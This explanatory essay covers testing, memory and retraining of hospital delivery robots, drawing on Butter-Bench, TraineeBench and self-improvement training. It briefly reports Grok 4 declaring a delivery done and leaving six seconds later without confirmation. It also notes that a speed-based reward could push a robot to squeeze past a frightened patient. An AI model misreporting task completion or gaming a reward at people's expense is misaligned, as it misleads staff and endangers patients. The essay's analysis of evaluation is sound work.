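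Butter-Bench includes a simple version of this, in which the robot has to wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter. The models succeeded in 10% of runs and the human operators in 67%. Grok 4 announced the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later. In one of the few successful runs, Claude Opus 4.1 asked the recipient to take the butter from its tray, said it would leave afterwards, and waited.

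Bai and colleagues found that 86 of the 120 heavy-stage plans contacted at least two different functions, such as nursing and technical support, compared with none at the light stage. Contacting more people doesn't make a handoff clearer. In a corridor, two people might arrive for the same patient, or each might assume the other is going.

After a drill, an observer could ask the nurse where the patient is, what is wrong and what the robot will do next. If she can't answer, the handoff has failed even if she acknowledged it. The observer should also record how long the robot blocked anyone's way.

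### Learning without losing earlier skills

If the bed is there again tomorrow, the robot would ideally remember the other route. How it remembers the route matters for testing, because changes of plan can last a few minutes or permanently.

Within a task, the robot adapts to what it has just seen, but it loses that adaptation when its working record is cleared. Long tasks need a better record, because without one the robot may look for the nurse in room 3 after it has already checked there. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets its models do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

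The robot can adapt through stored memory, by keeping notes or past examples and consulting them next time. Its model stays the same, and staff can read and delete the notes. But notes can be wrong or too general. For example, the robot could shorten "the south corridor was blocked at 9am" to "avoid the south corridor", which would add two minutes to every later trip.

Fu and colleagues found signs of this problem in TraineeBench. Agents worked for a simulated day, received feedback on what they had missed, wrote down lessons and then did the same kinds of tasks with different details. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both improved slightly on hard tasks but got worse on easy ones, perhaps because they had made few mistakes there to learn from and the lessons they did record were misleading. Some of the change may be due to the different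 task details rather than the notes. GPT-4o was poor at working out good advice for itself but could use it when people provided it. With human hints on a subset of hard tasks, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83.

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so it can affect tasks the robot didn't practise. For example, a robot that gets better at making coffee could get worse at folding shirts, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

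### Robots that learn from their own work

Amin and colleagues retrained a two-armed robot to make it better at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The robot attempts a task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People label each attempt a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain before success.

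The robot can then learn from good and bad moments in the same attempt. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the value function expected:

advantage = reward during the next steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Each step subtracts one point, so a state with a predicted 300 steps remaining has a value of −300. If the robot works for 50 steps and the prediction falls to 220, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If the prediction falls only to 290, the advantage is −40. The researchers label actions with an advantage above a set threshold as positive and the rest as negative, then train the robot's model on all the labelled actions. When the robot is working, they prompt the model for positive actions.

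On the hardest tasks, diverse laundry and espresso, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. The long runs are impressive, but each is a single case, and the company ran the tests itself. The criteria for success were demanding, though. A double espresso, for example, had to be ready within 200 seconds, with no critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee.

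To stop the model from drifting, the researchers start each round of training from the original general model rather than the previous round's result, and they use all the data collected so far. They produce a specialist for each task. The success rates measure how well each specialist does the task it practised, so they give little information about what it may have forgotten.

The method would need changes before a hospital could use it. Its rewards depend only on success and speed, so a robot that squeezed past a frightened patient to save five seconds would get a better score. The researchers also label every human correction as positive, which makes sense if an expert is steering, but a hurried clerk who shoved the robot aside would be teaching it to move like that. A hospital also couldn't let the robot learn by trial and error, as it can with shirts, because its mistakes could include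 dropping patients.

Later work reduces the amount of practice needed. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data. The company also reports that when it added laundry data from the robots of its partner Weave to the general training, the robot missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions per load. These are the companies' own results for one task, but they suggest that experience at the site where a robot works can help a lot.

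### Whether adaptation needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that researchers were wrong to start by building programs that reason about descriptions of the world. He built robots from layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each connected directly to sensors and motors. The robots had no central plan and responded to what they sensed instead of consulting an internal model of the world. Embodied cognition is the broader view that much of thinking depends on having a body and acting with it. If that is right, an agent that has only read about waiting rooms lacks something it can't get from more text.

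The opposing view is that a language model can already produce the right plan for an emergency and needs only cameras and motors to carry it out. A plan such as "stay with the patient and send someone for the triage nurse" makes sense whether it comes from a person, a robot or a screen. Bai and colleagues tested the language layer of a future robot for similar reasons, but accepted that their results might not apply to a physical one.

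In Butter-Bench, models that do well on written problems failed to notice an empty chair, as Brooks might have predicted. But Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training in reasoning about the physical world, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs (27%), compared with 12 of 30 (40%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that such training doesn't help, because the difference could easily be chance and Google doesn't say which version of Gemini the specialised model came from.

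The human operators used a web page with the same photos, maps and commands as the models and nearly always succeeded, so the robot's limited senses can't explain most of the models' failures. A supporter of embodied cognition would answer that the operators drew on decades of moving through rooms and waiting for people to take things from them. The experiment can't separate the effect of that experience from the effects of other differences between people and models.

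An agent can adapt without a body, since the registration agent on a screen can already switch to another procedure when a transfer fails. TraineeBench also shows that agents struggle to find hidden information even when the whole workplace is text, so a body wouldn't solve every problem. The timing, reach and force of movements seem least likely to carry over from language. Physical Intelligence's robots learned these from demonstrations and practice, but still used written sub-tasks to decide what to do next. It would be sensible for the hospital to test a robot's plans in text first and reject any that are bad there, but a robot that passes would still need a physical trial.

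### When to test the robot again

An agent that has learned on site is no longer the one the hospital evaluated. If the evaluation covered the model and scaffold together, as it should, a new stored note changes the tested system almost as surely as retraining does. The hospital needs to decide beforehand which changes require a new test.

| What has changed | What the hospital should test again |
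|---|---|
| The plan during one task, with nothing stored afterwards | Nothing, if the original tests included similar changes of plan |
| A stored note or example | The tasks it could affect, before the robot may use it |
| The model's parameters | Every task the robot may do, including those it didn't practise, and all the staged dangers |
| A sensor, wheel, map, building layout or permission | The tasks that depend on it |
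| Any of the above after an accident or near miss | The original situation and several variations, before the robot returns to work |

The testing in the third row takes a long time. Suppose a robot has ten skills, each with a 98% success rate before retraining. After retraining, the hospital runs each skill 50 times and investigates any that fails three or more times. If a skill's success rate has fallen to 90%, the hospital has an 89% chance of detecting the drop this way. At five minutes a run, testing all ten skills takes about 42 hours. Even if no skill has got worse, there is a 56% chance that at least one will fail three or more times, so the hospital would repeat the 50 runs for any skill that did.

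Nobody could do that after every shift. It is more practical to let the robot record its experience every day but update its model only occasionally, perhaps once a month, and to keep the old version so that staff can restore it. Between updates, the robot could still make temporary changes to its plans. Stored notes could require a clerk's approval, and notes about changing conditions, such as a blocked corridor, could have an expiry date.

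Buyers will increasingly have to do this themselves. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets customers upload their own data, adapt its models and run them on their own robots. A hospital that used the service would create a version of the model that the supplier had never tested on the hospital's robot in its building.

Fifty runs are also too few to detect an injury that happens once in 10,000 trips. After each retraining, a staff member should therefore again accompany the robot, with a stop button that doesn't depend on the network or the model.
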